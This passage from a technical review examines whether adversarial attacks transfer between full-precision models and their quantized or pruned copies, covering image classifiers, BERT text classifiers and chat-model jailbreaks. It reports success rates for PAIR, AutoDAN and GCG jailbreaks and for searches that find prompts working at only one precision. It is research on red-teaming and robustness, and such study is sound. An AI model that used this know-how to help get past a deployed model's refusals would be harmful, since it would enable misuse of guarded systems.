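The attacks had full access to the compressed networks, so this was a fairer test than one based only on transferred examples. But Thorsteinsson and colleagues used only AutoAttack's two versions of PGD and left out Square, its gradient-free attack, so they could have missed gradient masking in the int8 networks. One small int8 network, trained on pictures of clothing, scored 84.93% both on clean images and under attack, so either the figure is a misprint or the attack had no effect.

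### Protecting the server model

All the pruning, training and fine-tuning experiments above tested attacks on the compressed model, so they provide little evidence about attacks on a firm's server. Bernhard and colleagues tested the other direction, using examples made on the quantized networks. A server could run their ensemble, since memory matters less there.

On CIFAR-10, between 38% and 48% of BIM examples from the 2-bit to 4-bit networks were harmless to the ensemble, compared with 30% to 38% for the full-precision network alone. On SVHN, 81% or 82% were harmless to the ensemble, mostly because it declined to classify them. On examples from the 2-bit SVHN network, the ensemble was wrong 19% of the time and right about 9% of the time, while the full-precision network alone was wrong 45% of the time and right 55%. The ensemble could suit a server that can pass declined images to a human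 reviewer.

Adversarially training the original should protect the server too, because it reduces the damage even from an attacker who has the server's own gradients. How much it helps against an attacker with a device copy may depend on how the developer made the copy. An adversarially trained Wide ResNet had 87% accuracy on clean inputs and 83% on PGD examples from Lin and colleagues' separately trained VGG-16. In their tanh experiment, described earlier, the VGG-16 was adversarially trained as well, and its examples cut a full-precision ResNet-18's accuracy from 83.5% to 65.6%. The two experiments used different targets, but the results suggest that an adversarially trained source is better for attacking an adversarially trained target.

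An int8 copy rounded from an adversarially trained server model would be that kind of source. Ordinary fine-tuning might make the copy less useful for attacking the server, but it would also make the copy easy to fool on the device where it runs. A researcher could measure this trade-off by running PGD on Thorsteinsson and colleagues' compressed networks, with and without ordinary fine-tuning, and testing the resulting examples on the adversarially trained originals.

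Any defence that makes the compressed copy less similar to its original will probably also make the two disagree on more inputs. Attacks such as DIVA would then have more ways to fool the copy on the device while the original on the server still answers correctly.

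## Do the findings hold for language models and other large models?

The findings probably hold for language models, but few experiments have tested the same adversarial inputs on both a quantized language model and its original, and hardly any have done so for pruned models. In most results so far, the majority of inputs that work on the original also work on the quantized copy.

### What differs from small image classifiers

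Firms and hobbyists usually quantize only a language model's weights, to 4 or 8 bits, after training, and leave the activations in floating point. The "full-precision" original normally uses 16-bit floating-point numbers, most often in the BF16 format.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested a common 4-bit format that gives each group of 64 weights its own scale and offset, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. If the weights follow a bell curve, 64 of them span about 4.7 standard deviations, so the 16 levels are about 0.31 standard deviations apart. The typical rounding error is then about 9% of a standard deviation, compared with 14% in the earlier 4-bit example, and the cosine between the original and rounded weights is about 0.996. Copies this close should share most of their original's weaknesses.

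Rounding only the weights should also cause little gradient masking, and Bernhard and colleagues found none in image networks rounded this way. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) could not compute gradients directly on their 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, because its software does not provide them. They converted the rounded weights back to BF16, checked that the values were identical to those in the 4-bit model, and computed gradients as usual.

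The input also differs, because a language model reads tokens (words or pieces of words) and an attacker can only swap whole tokens. Rounding the input can't erase a change that large. The erasure of smaller changes by rounding was probably a large part of why DeepFool examples failed on int8 image classifiers.

An attack's success is harder to score on language models because the output is text. Someone has to decide whether a reply is harmful, and a tiny numerical difference can change an early word and then everything after it. Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 8-bit copies, in a test that fixed the opening words of each reply. Only 8%, 35% and 7% of the copies' replies exactly matched the originals'. The harmfulness verdict changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, although the overall share of harmful replies did not change significantly. We should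 therefore expect a few attacks to fail to transfer even to a nearly perfect copy.

### How much margin does an input need?

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a simple formula for how often quantization changes a decision. It concerns reward models, which score replies so that a developer can tell which of two is better. If the original prefers one reply by a margin m, and quantization adds a bell-shaped random error of typical size σ, then

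probability that the decision changes = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with no margin changes half the time, one with a margin of σ changes 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 2σ changes about 2% of the time. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the changed decisions had margins below 2σ.

The formula can underestimate how many decisions change. When a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B judged replies, 37.6% of its decisions changed, while the formula predicted 23.6%. Some of the changed decisions had margins of 3σ to 5σ.

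In other language models, too, the answers that change are concentrated among questions where the model is less confident. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one model gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions. Those questions accounted for at least 98% of the answers that changed at 8 bits and at least 86% at 4 bits. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), which covers pruning as well as quantization, links the number of changed decisions to how many margins lie near zero.

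All of these were ordinary inputs. An attack that stops at its first success tends to leave a small margin, so the formula predicts that many of the inputs it produces will fail on a quantized copy, as minimum-distance images did. Inputs with a large margin should transfer.

### Text classifiers

The closest parallel to the int8 image experiments is *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers* (Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues, 2024). It tested BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and the emotion in tweets. The int8 copies were made without retraining, by rounding both weights and activations. Three attacks produced adversarial texts by replacing words with similar ones, and the original and int8 versions classified the same texts. The table shows BERT's accuracy and the share of the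 original's accuracy loss that carried over to the int8 copy.

| Attack | SST-2: original | SST-2: int8 | Carried over | Emotion: original | Emotion: int8 | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 6.0% | 27.0% | 75% | 2.0% | 19.9% | 79% |
| PSO | 7.0% | 16.0% | 89% | 7.8% | 13.5% | 92% |
| PWWS | 12.0% | 55.7% | 46% | 6.9% | 29.3% | 73% |

For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, between 59% and 95% of adversarial inputs transferred. Most of these rates fall between those of the minimum-distance attacks and AutoAttack on int8 CIFAR-10, as JSMA's did. This is plausible because the attacks stop once the label changes, but their steps can be as large as a whole word.

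Neshaei and colleagues conclude that quantization makes the classifiers more robust, and rate it above adversarial training. But their experiment measures only transfer. An attacker who can query the int8 copy would run the word-swapping attack directly on it, and might do as much damage as on the original.

### Chat models

For chat models, the usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. In *HarmLevelBench*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) made jailbreaks against Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, for 56 harmful questions. They then tried them on copies of the model quantized with AWQ and GPTQ, two post-training methods that usually store weights in 4 bits. The table shows how often human raters judged the attack successful.

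| Prompts | Original | AWQ, attacked directly | AWQ, prompts from original | GPTQ, prompts from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 33.9% | 44.6% | 44.6% | 39.3% |
| PAIR | 94.6% | 85.7% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| GCG | 92.9% | 66.1% | 42.9% | 48.2% |

The plain questions provide a baseline, as clean accuracy does for images. Relative to that baseline, the transferred PAIR and AutoDAN prompts had a little over half the effect of direct attacks on the AWQ copy, and the transferred GCG prompts had no effect. Direct attacks were more effective than transferred ones in all three cases, whereas gradient masking would make the transferred ones more effective.

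Transfer here is weaker than expected for such close copies, and some of the drop may be noise. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that jailbreak success can fall by up to 30 percentage points, even on the model the prompts were made for, when each prompt is required to work more than once. PAIR and AutoDAN lost 28 to 32 points on the quantized copies. Rerunning the same prompts on the original Vicuna would show how much of that loss is due to quantization. GCG's loss of 45 to 50 points is probably too large to be all noise, though with 56 questions each percentage has a standard error of up to 7 points.

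The result also depends on how the replies are scored. A GPT model also rated them, and according to its ratings the original fully complied with the GCG prompts on 41.1% of questions and the AWQ copy on 62.5%. By that measure, the attack was stronger after transfer.

Kaya's experiment used more prompts (400 existing jailbreaks) and had less noise, because the models always chose the most likely next word instead of sampling randomly. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the prompts at BF16 and 34.8% at 4 bits. Fifty-four prompts worked only on the BF16 original, and 13 worked only on the 4-bit copy. By these counts, 126 prompts worked on both, which is 70% of the 180 that worked on the original and 91% of the 139 that worked on the copy.

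Transfer is not always higher in the same direction. In the test with fixed opening words, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B complied more often than its original, and the same calculation gives 67% from original to copy and 50% from copy to original. Neither set of inputs was optimized on one version of the model, so the percentages measure how much the two versions' failures overlap. Prompts optimized on one version could transfer better or worse.

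These results also show why transfer must be distinguished from a model's overall rate of refusing harmful requests. Two versions could each comply with 40% of prompts, with all of those prompts in common or none. The overall compliance rate also doesn't move in a consistent direction. It fell for Llama-3.2-3B, but in Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B complied with 35.9% of harmful requests at BF16 and 44.1% at 4 bits, without any attack. Kaya found that random errors of the same size as the rounding error had almost no effect on average, so the direction seems to depend on the particular rounding errors in each copy.

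### Prompts that work at only one precision

DIVA, described earlier, found images that fool only the compressed copy of a classifier. Two groups have looked for prompts that fool only the compressed copy of a language model, with very different results.

Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a single piece of text that would make 4-bit Qwen3-4B comply with many different requests while the BF16 original refused. On 426 requests not used in the search, the text widened the compliance gap between the two versions only from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mostly because the original refused more often. The gap grew by 29 points on the 24 requests used in the search, which means that much of the effect did not generalize. Under a cruder scoring method that only looks for typical refusal phrases, the gap on the new requests was 35.5 points. Evidently, many of the 4-bit model's replies sounded compliant but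 did not provide what was requested.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, ran a separate search for each of 50 harmful requests on four models with about 7 billion weights each. A search succeeded when the lower-precision version complied and the higher-precision version refused. The average success rate was 99.5% for int8 against int16, and still 84.0% for FP16 against BF16, two 16-bit floating-point formats that differ only in how they divide their bits.

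A search with a smaller budget also covered the 16-bit formats in both directions. It found prompts that worked only at FP16 for 62% to 92% of requests, depending on the model, and prompts that worked only at BF16 for 52% to 72%. An ordinary jailbreak search, which targets one version and ignores the other, found such prompts for 50% of requests on Vicuna-7B and 8% on Llama-2-7B.

The two studies are compatible. Finding one prompt for one request is much easier than finding a text that works on hundreds. Wang and colleagues also scored replies by their refusal phrases, the measure that gave Agnihotri and colleagues their largest gap. A search that counts intermediate prompts will also find many that lie almost exactly on the boundary between refusing and complying. Such prompts exist for most requests, even when the two versions are nearly identical, but the success rates do not measure how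 often an ordinary successful jailbreak fails to transfer.

When Wang and colleagues had the models choose words at random, as most chatbots do, success rates were between 90% and 100%. Random choice can itself make one version comply and the other refuse, so those rates are weaker evidence about the effect of precision.

### Pruned models and vision-language models

There is little evidence on pruned language models. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) compares Llama 2 with a copy that has lost 20% of its weights, using ten kinds of jailbreak. The pruned copy assigned the wording of the jailbreak prompts a lower probability than the original did, even where both assigned the underlying request equal probability. That might make jailbreaks transfer less well to the copy, but the difference does not measure how often they transfer. In the other direction, He and colleagues' pruned language-model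 classifier, mentioned earlier, produced useful training attacks on the full model if the pruning was careful.

For vision-language models, the closest comparison uses blurred pictures instead of adversarial ones. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 pictures, and both scored 97% when the pictures were blurred. The paper reports that blurring lowered the 4-bit version's accuracy by three points and did not lower the 16-bit version's. But the test used only pictures that the 4-bit version had already answered correctly, so it started at 100%, while the 16-bit version started at 97%.

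### Are quantized language models easier targets?

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues), a July 2026 survey of language models on local hardware, states that transferred attacks often succeed more against quantized models than against uncompressed ones. The work it cites on transfer is the quantization-aware attack of Yang and colleagues. They studied image classifiers and mainly recommend quantized models as sources for attacks, not as easier targets.

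In their figures for matched targets, given earlier, examples made on a full-precision ResNet fooled 2-bit networks less often than full-precision networks of the same design, which is evidence against the claim. The claim might come from their averages, which are higher for quantized networks than for full-precision ones, but those averages cover different sets of networks.

The int8 image results do not support the claim either. Every attack in Costa and Pinto's CIFAR-10 comparison did at least slightly less damage to the int8 copy than to the original. Results from one-bit networks give the claim some support, since Galloway and colleagues' transferred FGSM examples hurt binarized digit classifiers more than full-precision ones. But those networks rounded their activations as well as their weights, and they are very different from a 4-bit chat model.

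Huang and colleagues' explanation has the same problem. They argue that attackers use a smooth full-precision model because rounding makes gradients vanish. This argument applies to rounded activations, but the library they used for their 4-bit tests rounds only weights.

Those tests measured refusals rather than transfer, and used only ten harmful prompts. Of six models, two refused one more prompt at 4 bits, one refused one fewer, and three did not change. One of those three was a Llama model stored in 4 bits in both tests. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) found similarly mixed results in models that write code. The quantized version was more robust to altered inputs in 51.6% of comparisons, and the original in 42.9%.
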